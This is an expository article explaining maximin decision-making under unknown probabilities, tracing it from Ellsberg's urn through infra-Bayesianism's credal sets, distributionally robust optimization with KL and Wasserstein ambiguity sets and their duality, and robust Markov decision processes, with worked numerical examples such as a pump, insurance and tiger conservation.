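# Robust reinforcement learning, distributionally robust optimization and infra-Bayesianism

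## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Robust reinforcement learning, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and infra-Bayesianism are mathematical approaches to making good decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns from rewards how to act. Its robust variants look for behaviour that still performs well when the environment differs from the one used in training. DRO comes from operations research and fits a decision or statistical model to a range of possible data distributions at once. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have published since 2020 for use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

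Robust reinforcement learning, distributionally robust optimization and infra-Bayesianism all use the same decision rule. An agent following it considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, finds the worst expected result for each action across that set, and picks the action for which this result is best. The rule is older than all three approaches, and a bet on coloured balls shows how it works.

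### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Before someone draws a ball at random, the player chooses between two bets, one that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. The player then chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays $100 if it is black or yellow.

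People very often choose red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the two bets with known probabilities of winning, 1/3 and 2/3. Each choice looks unremarkable alone, but no assignment of probabilities is consistent with both. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that p(black) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), so black is more probable than red. The two choices together violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. It says that if two bets pay the same when the ball is yellow, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg tried such choices on the leading decision theorists of the day. Some kept to the principle, while others, including Savage, stood by their conflicting answers after thinking them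 over.

Ellsberg traced the difference between the bets to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. The player faces risk when betting on red and Knightian uncertainty when betting on black.

The player still knows that the probability of red is 1/3. If x is the probability of black, the possible distributions over red, black and yellow are (1/3, x, 2/3 − x), with x anywhere from 0 to 2/3. These form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions that the agent treats as admissible. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its edges, here the urn with no black balls and the urn with no yellow ones. A real urn allows only 61 mixtures, from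 0 to 60 black balls. Including the averages between them doesn't change the lowest or highest expected value of a bet, because the bet's expected value under an average of two distributions always lies between its expected values under the two.

The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the set. For a payoff f and a credal set C:

lower expectation of f = minimum, over all p in C, of E_p[f]

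| $100 if the ball is | Expected value | Lower expectation | Highest expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $100 × x | $0 | $66.67 |
| red or yellow | $100 × (1 − x) | $33.33 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Maximin picks the action with the highest lower expectation. It prefers red ($33.33) to black ($0), and "black or yellow" ($66.67) to "red or yellow" ($33.33). Ellsberg repeatedly found this pattern of preferences. Maximin takes the minimum over expected values. As Ellsberg pointed out, a player who looked only at the worst single outcome would be indifferent among all four bets, because each can pay nothing.

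The worst distribution also depends on the bet. For a bet on black, it is the one with no black balls, and for a bet on "red or yellow", it is the one with no yellow balls. Maximin can therefore produce choices that no single distribution explains. Writers on robust methods often describe the minimum as the move of an opponent, "nature", who sees the chosen bet and then fills the urn.

### What the rule buys and what it costs

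If the true distribution lies in the credal set, an action's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation, so maximin picks the action with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for this rule. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if by maximin over a convex set of distributions that those preferences uniquely determine.

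Maximizing the worst-case expectation can lead to excessive caution. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, describes an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. If the credal set lets the probability of black range from 0 to 1, a bet on black has a lower expectation of zero, so maximin ranks it below a bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones, a ranking few people would share. A narrower set, with the probability of black between 0.4 and 0.6, removes the absurdity, but the player has no information that justifies those limits. They might reflect a hunch about urns or only a greater tolerance for uncertainty. Hill explains that the theory cannot separate the two, because the more uncertainty-averse of two agents with the same utility function is the one with the larger set. Engineers face the same difficulty whenever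 they have to decide how large a set to guard against.

Ellsberg did not recommend maximin alone either, because it ignores any evidence the player has about which distributions are likelier. The 1961 article proposes a weighted average of a bet's expected value under the player's best estimate and its lower expectation, with more weight on the estimate the more the player trusts it. With equal thirds as the estimate and a weight of one quarter on it, the bet on black scores $8.33, well below the $33.33 for red. Other rules mix the worst case with the best case. Still others prefer one action to another only if every distribution in the set agrees, which leaves many pairs unranked, including Ellsberg's bets. The book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes a trade-off between relying only on best guesses, which overlooks dangers worth considering, and focusing only on bad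 outcomes, which can produce extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary conditions.

Pure maximin describes people poorly. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collected 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns, in which the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8 to 93 percent and averaged 56.6 percent. The average was lower, at 51.2 percent, in the experiments that tested for a strict preference, where subjects could not use the known colour just to break a tie. Suspicion of the experimenter might explain some of the aversion, so Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer the nails into a board through which rubber balls then bounced into bins. The bins determined the mix of colours, so nobody knew the odds. About 40 percent of the subjects still avoided the ambiguous colour, and roughly a quarter sought it out.

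Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three outcomes, one with probability 1/3 and two with unknown probabilities summing to 2/3. On a scale where a weight of 1 on the worst case is pure maximin and 1/2 is ordinary expected utility, the best-fitting weights clustered just above 1/2. A model of this kind explained the choices of 42.9 percent of the subjects better than a model with equal probabilities, which did better for another 44.8 percent. Most people do not choose by maximin, so the case for building it into a machine has to rest on its worst-case guarantee.

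### Decisions in sequence

Unlike someone betting on a single draw, most agents of interest act repeatedly, and each action affects what they can do next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. To compare policies over an endless future, theorists usually discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some number γ below 1, so that near rewards count for more and the total stays finite.

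A pump has two states, working and broken. If run slowly, it earns $6 a day and never breaks. If run fast, it earns $10 a day but breaks overnight with probability p, and once broken it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always running slowly is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = $60. The value V of always running fast satisfies V = 10 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V, so V = 10 / (0.1 + 0.9p). That is $68.97 if p is 0.05 and $52.63 if p is 0.10, and the two policies are worth the same when p is about 0.074. An owner who knows only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.10 faces the same kind of choice as in the urn example. The lower expectation of running fast, which is its worst case over that range, is $52.63. This is less than $60, so the maximin choice is to run the pump slowly.

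Regret is the gap between a benchmark reward and the reward that a choice or a learning method obtained, so its meaning depends on the benchmark. Here the benchmark is the discounted reward of whichever of the two policies is better for the true p. The cautious owner then has a regret of $8.97 if p is 0.05, and the owner who always ran the pump fast has a regret of $7.37 if p is 0.10. Learning theorists usually study total regret over many rounds. When that total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, so in the long run the learner earns as much per round as the benchmark.

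### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

An owner with many such pumps could learn p from experience. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses about the environment, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. The guarantees for this method assume realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. Under this assumption, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions about what happens under the policy it follows converge to the truth, but its beliefs about what would have happened under other policies can stay wrong forever.

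*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, uses a coin to show what can happen when a learner's assumptions are wrong. The learner assumes that the flips are independent with a fixed bias, and starts by treating all biases as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2). If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the learner misses the pattern and its estimate converges to 1/2, which is a tolerable summary of how often heads comes up.

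Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every run of heads, the formula gives another head a probability of 2/3, but the next run consists entirely of tails. The learner also adapts more slowly as it sees more flips. After 2,047 flips, 1,365 of them heads, its distribution over the bias is centred on 2/3 with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The next 2,048 flips are all tails. The learner needs 683 of them before it rates a tail as likely as a head, and by the end of the run its distribution is narrowly centred on 1/3. Its beliefs narrow around one wrong value after another because all its hypotheses describe a coin with a fixed bias.

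Anyone who has seen the sequence can repair this learner by adding doubling runs to its prior. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that no such repair is ever complete for an agent in the real world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent as a whole. The world takes more, because it contains the agent itself and may contain other agents of equal or greater power that are modelling this one. Self-prediction also fails because an agent that learns of a forecast of its own action can do the opposite. A Bayesian agent therefore assigns probability one to the world being computationally simple, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief" and considers false. Some guarantees still hold for worlds that settle into stable long-run frequencies, but the doubling coin never settles, and Kosoy doubts that the interesting parts of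 the real world do.

A reader of the introduction objected that learning a hypothesis need not require computing it. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it faces. One gives the size of a network's largest group of mutually connected points, and the other gives the size of its largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to calculate for large networks, but a learner who may choose the test case can tell them apart with a single network of n points, all connected to one another, for which the answer is either n or 1. Someone replied under the post that the example was valid but that such cases were contrived. They found it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that a learner can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. This step of the argument therefore rests on a judgement of plausibility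 rather than a proof, though the judgement is hard to dispute for an agent that shares its world with equally capable agents.

Credal sets help because a set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others are arbitrary, and may be impossible for any computer to predict. The set of all distributions that fit this description is easy to specify. Averaging them into a single distribution would no longer leave the arbitrary bits open, because the average assigns definite probabilities to them too. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis only has to be true of the regularity it describes.

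The introduction combines this idea with maximin in a betting game. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that a bet cannot influence the true answer, expects to gain five cents a round and accepts. But Omega foresees both Bob's bets and the answers, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his real expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. An agent whose credal set contains every way in which Omega might select the question refuses to bet, because each bet has a negative lower expectation and refusing has a lower expectation of zero. With the same credal set, it would also refuse if the question were chosen by a coin toss, and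 so miss an expected gain of five cents a round.

Economists arrived at maximin by studying bettors who distrust unknown odds, engineers by working with models that fit their data imperfectly, and the alignment researchers Kosoy and Appel by studying agents too small to model their world. Their agreement may be evidence that the rule is sound, or it may show only that anyone who replaces a single probability with a set of probabilities, and still wants one number to maximize, will think of taking the minimum. If the engineers already had the rule, there is also the question of what the alignment researchers added to it.

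## Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization applies the maximin rule to a single decision. Its users usually count losses instead of rewards, so the worst expected result is the highest expected loss, and the rule becomes:

choose the decision x that minimizes the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[loss(x, Z)]

Z is the uncertain quantity, such as next month's demand for a product. U is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the designer fixes in advance.

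The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes DRO as a blend of stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, minimizes the expected loss under one distribution. That distribution is usually an estimate, and the decision that looks best under it tends to be one whose losses it understates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which can be far too cautious. DRO keeps probabilities but guards against the worst distribution in a set. The first example of DRO dates from 1958, when Herbert Scarf worked out how many copies a newsvendor should stock when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand.

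### An example with two options

A firm can leave a machine uninsured (option A) or insure it (option B). Option A loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Option B always loses 1.5, the price of the insurance. Option A is better on average, with a mean loss of 1 against 1.5.

Now suppose the firm distrusts its estimate and considers every distribution that at most doubles the estimated probability of any outcome. In the worst case, a breakdown has probability 0.2 and A's expected loss is 2. B still loses 1.5, so the firm should choose B. The choice depends on the size of the set, since the firm should insure whenever the maximum allowed factor exceeds 1.5.

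### Types of ambiguity set

Designers have many other ways to define the set, and each guards against a different kind of error.

A moment set contains every distribution that satisfies conditions on averages, such as a given mean or variance. A designer who uses one relies on those averages and assumes nothing else about the distribution's shape. If the firm is sure only that the damage is never negative and averages 1, then the probability that the damage is 10 or more is at most 1/10, by Markov's inequality. The distribution that reaches this bound puts probability 0.9 on no damage and 0.1 on damage of exactly 10, as in option A. But the mean loss of an uninsured machine is 1 under every distribution in this set, so the firm would never insure. A moment set doesn't protect against errors in the averages unless the designer lets them vary too.

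Very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set may contain many distributions that plentiful data would rule out. This led researchers in the 2010s to use sets that contain every distribution within a given distance, called the radius, of a central distribution. The central distribution is often the empirical distribution, which gives each past observation equal weight.

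One such measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of log(Q(z)/P(z)). It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under P. It is one of the φ-divergences, which compare two distributions' probabilities outcome by outcome. Using a KL ball assumes that the list of possible outcomes is right and only their frequencies may be wrong. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, the ball excludes every distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the distribution at its centre. If the true probability of a breakdown is 0.1, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the firm's 20 records shows one. In that case, no KL ball around those records, however large, contains a distribution in which breakdowns can happen.

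The total variation distance, another member of the family, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A ball of radius 0.1 suits a designer who suspects that up to a tenth of the data come from some arbitrary source.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. A designer who uses a Wasserstein ball allows for errors in the values themselves. For example, changing the breakdown damage from 10 to 20 moves a probability of 0.1 by 10 units, which gives a distance of 1. A ball of radius 1 therefore includes a machine that loses 20 with probability 0.1.

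The designer may also know the distribution for each group in the data but not the proportions in which the groups will appear. The ambiguity set then contains all mixtures of the group distributions. No mixture has a higher expected loss than the worst group, so group DRO minimizes the highest expected loss among the groups. Suppose nine in ten of the firm's past machines were of a type that breaks down with probability 0.08, and the rest were of a type that breaks down with probability 0.28. The overall rate is still 0.1, but the worst-case expected loss without insurance is 2.8.

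| Ambiguity set | Error it guards against | Worst mean loss of option A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean damage of exactly 1 | Wrong shape, right average | 1.0 |
| No probability more than doubles | Frequencies too low by up to a factor of two | 2.0 |
| KL ball, radius 0.0444 | Wrong frequencies of known outcomes | 2.0 |
| Total variation ball, radius 0.1, damage at most 10 | A tenth of the probability in the wrong place | 2.0 |
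| Wasserstein ball, radius 1 | Wrong amounts of damage | 2.0 |
| Mixtures of the two machine types | Unknown proportions of known groups | 2.8 |

Designers can also combine sets, even ones from different families. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations that make this practical.

### Duality

The inner maximum looks hard to compute. If Z can take infinitely many values, nature chooses infinitely many probabilities, and the designer has to solve nature's problem for every decision under consideration. Duality replaces the maximum with a minimum over a few numbers. For a KL ball of radius ρ around P, one number λ is enough:

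maximum of E_Q[loss] over the ball = minimum over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)]

The proof uses a "tilted" distribution, Q_λ, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(loss/λ) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Bad outcomes gain weight, and they gain more when λ is small. For any distribution Q, writing out the definition of the divergence between Q and Q_λ gives:

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[loss]/λ + log E_P[exp(loss/λ)]

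Because a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives E_Q[loss] ≤ λ KL(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)]. Inside the ball, KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ, so λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)] is an upper bound on the expected loss for every λ > 0. The bound is exact if Q is the tilted distribution Q_λ and lies on the edge of the ball. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the divergence of Q_λ from P rises from zero, so for a moderate ρ some λ puts Q_λ on the edge. If ρ is too large for that, the ball contains a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the bound approaches the worst loss as λ goes to zero.

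In the insurance example, λ = 12.33 makes exp(10/λ) equal to 2.25. The tilted probability of a breakdown is then 0.1 × 2.25 / (0.1 × 2.25 + 0.9) = 0.2, and the tilted distribution's divergence from the original is 0.0444. With this divergence as the radius, the first term of the dual is 12.33 × 0.0444 = 0.55 and the second is 12.33 × log 1.125 = 1.45, which add up to 2, the worst mean in the table. The firm is indifferent between A and B at a radius of 0.0122, where the worst-case probability of a breakdown is 0.15. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves that no distribution on the same outcomes can diverge from the centre by more than the logarithm of one over the centre's smallest probability. In the example this is log 10, or about 2.3, and a ball of that radius includes the distribution under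 which a breakdown is certain.

The dual makes the method computable. It contains only an expectation under P, which a computer can estimate by averaging over samples from P. It also replaces a minimum of a maximum with a single minimization over x and λ. If the loss is convex in x, meaning that the loss of the average of two decisions is never more than the average of their losses, this minimization is convex too, and standard software can find its global minimum. The formula requires E_P[exp(loss/λ)] to be finite for some λ. If P gives extreme losses too much probability, this expectation is infinite for every λ, and the worst-case expected loss is infinite too.

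Similar formulas exist for Wasserstein balls and many moment sets, but duality does not make the problem manageable for every set. Kuhn and colleagues note that conditions on moments higher than the second generally lead to NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm can solve efficiently in all cases.

### Penalties and risk measures

For many sets of distributions, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty. This connects DRO to regularization, which adds a penalty to a statistical model's training objective to keep the model from fitting the quirks of its data too closely.

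With a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst mean loss is at most the average loss plus r times the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction methods. The designer can therefore interpret the usual penalty on large coefficients as protection against shifted data. With a KL ball around a normal distribution and a loss that is linear in Z, minimizing the dual over λ gives the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. An investor who uses such a ball trades expected return against volatility, as investors did long before DRO.

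A large radius can make a decision insensitive to the data. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result of Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on portfolios with Wasserstein sets. As the radius grows without limit, the best policy is to divide the money equally among all the assets, as many investors already do.

A risk measure is a rule that assigns a number to an uncertain loss, usually giving bad outcomes extra weight. It is called coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms, one of which is that merging two positions must not increase the total risk. Artzner and others proved in 1999 that, under a technical condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution that at most doubles each probability, the worst-case expectation is the average loss over the worst half of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk.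 For option A, the worst half consists of the 10 percent of cases with a breakdown and another 40 percent without one, so the average loss is 1/0.5 = 2.

A person who fully trusts the probabilities but is averse to risk can thus make the same choices as one who distrusts the probabilities but is neutral about risk. The firm's decision to insure is consistent with either attitude.

The second term of the KL dual, λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)], is also a risk measure. It equals the maximum, over all distributions Q, of the mean loss under Q minus λ times the KL divergence of Q from P. *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) notes that the radius ρ matching a given λ depends on the action, so fixing λ is different from fixing ρ. In the insurance example, a firm that fixes ρ at 0.0444 scores option A at 2 and buys the insurance, while a firm that fixes λ at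 12.33 scores option A at 1.45 and does not buy it.

### Where the radius comes from

A statistical test can supply the radius. If the designer reverses the KL divergence, measuring from the data to the candidate distribution, the ball contains exactly the distributions that the G-test, a standard goodness-of-fit test, does not reject at a chosen significance level. For two outcomes, n records and a 5 percent level, the radius is 3.84/(2n). With 10 breakdowns in 100 records, the set includes breakdown probabilities up to 0.169, so option A's worst mean is 1.69 and the firm insures. With 40 breakdowns in 400 records, the worst mean is 1.32 and the firm does not insure. At this 10 percent breakdown rate, the decision changes at about 176 records.

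Kuhn and colleagues describe two results about such sets. If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does here, the worst-case loss is the tightest possible upper confidence bound on the true expected loss for large n and a fixed confidence level. If the radius stays constant, the probability that the true expected loss exceeds the bound falls exponentially with n, but the bound remains conservative however large n gets.

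The radius derived from statistical theory is often larger than practitioners want. They commonly use cross-validation instead, computing decisions for several radii on one part of the data and keeping the radius that performs best on the rest. This usually gives better average results than a conservative bound, but the chosen radius may be too small for the ball to contain the true distribution, as it was originally meant to.

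### When the model at the centre is wrong

With few observations, a designer may prefer to centre the ball on a fitted model, such as a normal distribution. A Bayesian expresses uncertainty about the fit as a posterior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) uses the posterior to build two kinds of ambiguity set. The "posterior predictive" set is a KL ball around the average of the model's distributions, weighted by the posterior. The "posterior expectation" set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the model, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε. For a large class of standard models, this averaged divergence equals the divergence from one member of the model family plus a constant that reflects how uncertain the posterior is. The set is then a KL ball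 around that member with radius ε minus the constant, so the simple dual applies. If ε is below the constant, the set is empty.

The main alternative, Bayesian DRO, finds the worst case in a ball of distributions around the model for each possible parameter value, then averages these worst cases over the posterior. The result doesn't correspond to a single worst-case distribution, and computing it requires sampling both the parameters and the data.

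Dellaporta and colleagues compared the three methods on a newsvendor who pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. They drew 20 observations of demand, computed the orders, tested them on 50 new observations, and repeated this 500 times. When demand for five products was normally distributed and the model was also normal, both Bayesian ambiguity sets did better than Bayesian DRO. For every radius that Bayesian DRO used, some radius for the new sets gave costs with a lower mean and variance. In the single-product tests, the new sets did better only when the computer drew 25 or 100 samples to estimate the expectations. With 900 samples, all three methods did about equally well, so the benefit of the new sets in those tests is mostly that they need less computation.

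The second test used weekly returns on 28 stocks, with 52 weeks for fitting and the next 12 for testing, over 109 periods. The posterior expectation set matched Bayesian DRO on risk and return, but the posterior predictive set did worse. Solving the problem with the posterior expectation set took about 0.01 seconds, compared with more than three seconds for Bayesian DRO, because its worst case has a closed form, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

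In most of these tests the model family contained the true distribution. When it does not, the posterior can give the ball a poor centre, and the designer has to enlarge the ball until it includes the true distribution. *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of the data are outliers. The averaged KL divergence to the true distribution was 0.42, but the divergence to a misleading distribution with too high a mean was only 0.17. Any ball large enough to include the true distribution therefore also included the misleading one, and the designer had to guard against both.

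Their remedy changes both the centre and the distance. It reweights the data at random many times, fits the model to each reweighted version, and uses the average of the fitted distributions as the centre. It measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, taken over a class of smooth functions. When these functions are bounded, a few extreme observations have only a limited effect. In the example with outliers, the true distribution was then 0.55 from the centre and the misleading one 0.65, so a radius of 0.6 includes the true distribution and excludes the misleading one.

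In one experiment, demand for a single product clusters around either 10 or 60 units, but the model allows only one peak. Standard Bayesian fitting puts the peak in between. If it is at 35, the newsvendor orders about 38 units, too few on busy days and too many on quiet ones, at an average cost of about 130. Ordering 60 would cost about 75, ignoring the small spread within each cluster. The KL-based methods corrected the error only at very large radii, whereas the robust fitting method found both peaks. It still did not beat the simplest alternative, a ball around the raw data with the same distance measure. For most radii below 1, that ball gave a slightly lower mean cost but a higher variance. With five products, it gave a lower mean cost and a lower variance.

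The robust centre was most useful when the training data contained outliers that were absent from the test data, since outliers distort a ball around the raw data too. With 10 or 20 percent contamination, the robust centre gave the best balance of mean and variance, but with none, the earlier Bayesian sets did better. It was also slow, taking 275 seconds to solve for the demand with two peaks, against 2.2 seconds for the ball around the raw data and 0.3 seconds for the earlier Bayesian sets. The extra solving time is justified only if a designer has some reason to expect bad data.

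### A margin or a claim about the world

An ambiguity set can represent either a safety margin around an estimate or a claim that the true distribution lies inside the set, and the formula is the same in both cases.

Some guarantees of DRO hold even when the set excludes the true distribution. If demand varies continuously, the true distribution gives probability zero to the exact values in the records. Its divergence from the data is therefore infinite, and no G-test ball of finite radius contains it. The worst-case loss over the ball is still a valid confidence bound for large n. The designer uses the ball only to set the size of the penalty added to the average loss, and doesn't have to regard any distribution in it as a real possibility. The same is true when cross-validation sets the radius.

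Group DRO does depend on a claim about the world. The firm's worst mean loss of 2.8 holds only if every future machine belongs to one of the two known types. A third type that breaks down with probability 0.4 would have a mean loss of 4. Kosoy's set of bit sequences in which every second bit is zero also represents a claim about the world, and it has no central estimate.

A margin for sampling error can shrink to zero as data accumulate, and DRO then becomes ordinary minimization of expected loss under the true distribution. A claim can include uncertainty that more data would not remove. For example, more records of the two machine types would improve the firm's estimate of each type's breakdown rate, but the firm could not learn from them which type it will run next.

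The radius that Dellaporta and colleagues derive for their robust sets has two parts. The first covers sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second is the distance from the true distribution to the nearest one in the model family, which no amount of data reduces. This distance measures how badly realizability fails, the problem that led Kosoy to credal sets. DRO can account for this failure by adding the distance to the radius, but the designer has to estimate it from outside the model.

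## Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies maximin to sequential decisions. It has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but the designer supplies an ambiguity set of transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. The best policy maximizes the lower expectation of discounted reward. The pump owner who knew only a range for the probability of a breakdown was solving a small robust MDP.

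In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) trace the idea to 1973 and list applications in medicine, hospital operations, energy systems and the disruption of nuclear weapons projects.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value V(s) of a state is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can earn from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

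V(s) = maximum over actions a of E_p[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p is the distribution of the next state s′ after action a in state s, and r is the reward. The equation reduces planning an endless sequence of actions to choosing a single action, because the values of the next states already account for everything that comes later.

Now suppose the designer gives each state-action pair its own ambiguity set U(s, a), and nature's pick from one set never restricts its pick from another. This assumption is called state-action rectangularity. The equation then becomes the robust Bellman equation, in which the agent maximizes a lower expectation:

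V(s) = maximum over a of minimum over p in U(s, a) of E_p[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The solution V of the robust Bellman equation is the best worst-case value. If an agent always takes the maximizing action, its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least V(s), whatever distribution nature picks. This holds at every step, and the discounted value of the state reached after n steps goes to zero as n grows, so the agent's expected total discounted reward is at least V(s). But nature can pick the minimizing distribution for every state and action. Then no action makes the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceed V(s), so no policy earns more than V(s) in total, even one that depends on the whole history. This second half of the argument needs rectangularity, because nature's separate picks must together form a member of the ambiguity set.

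Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly inserting the latest version into the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their discounted expectations under any p differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over a can't increase that difference, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error to about a tenth of its initial size.

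Each inner minimum is a small DRO problem in which the payoff is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If U(s, a) is a KL ball, the dual formula for KL balls reduces this problem to an optimization over one scalar variable.

### Managing a tiger population

One example of such a model, known in the infra-Bayesian literature as a supra-MDP, concerns a local population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group either manages the population by acting against poachers or spends its money elsewhere. Extinction is permanent, and its annual probability is 0.06 with management. Without management, the probability depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with factors such as the supply of prey. The group's best estimates are 0.08 if they are well connected and 0.2 if they are poorly connected, so the ambiguity set contains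 every probability in that range.

The original example doesn't specify losses, so to calculate with it we assume a loss of 1 a year once the tigers are extinct, 0.2 a year for managing them while they survive, and a discount factor of 0.9.

The total cost of extinction is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The cost W of always managing satisfies W = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × W), which gives W = 4.81. If the group never manages and the yearly probability of extinction is p, the cost is 9p / (0.1 + 0.9p). This is 4.19 if p is 0.08 and 6.43 if p is 0.2. Under maximin, the group manages, because 4.81 is less than the worst-case cost of never managing, 6.43. It would do nothing only if it were sure that p was below about 0.103.

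The robust Bellman equation also rules out mixed plans. If the group does nothing for one year and manages from then on, the worst-case cost is 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.81) = 5.26, which is more than the 4.81 for managing from the start.

### When one unknown affects several actions

State-action rectangularity fits poorly when the same unknown quantity affects several actions. Under the weaker assumption of state rectangularity, nature still chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another.

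*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a room with two exits. In each period the agent tries one exit. Exit A opens with probability p and exit B with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. Once outside, the agent earns 1 every period, and leaving by B earns an extra 1 immediately. The discount factor is 1/2. Always trying A earns nothing if p is 0, and always trying B earns nothing if p is 1. But an agent that tries A with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and otherwise tries B earns an expected discounted total of about 0.85 for every value of p.

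Randomizing helps because nature must set p before the agent's exit is drawn. Under state-action rectangularity, nature could shut both exits, and the agent would earn nothing whatever it did. The worst-case value of a random choice is then a weighted average of the actions' separate worst-case values, which is never higher than the best of them, so state-action rectangular problems always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. State-rectangular problems may not, and Grand-Clément points out that it can be hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare why a decision should be partly random.

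### Nature as a player

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, two players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. A robust MDP is a stochastic game between the agent and nature. Under state-action rectangularity, the players take turns, and nature sees the agent's action before it picks a distribution. Under state rectangularity, they move at the same time, so a predictable agent can do worse than one that randomizes, as in rock-paper-scissors.

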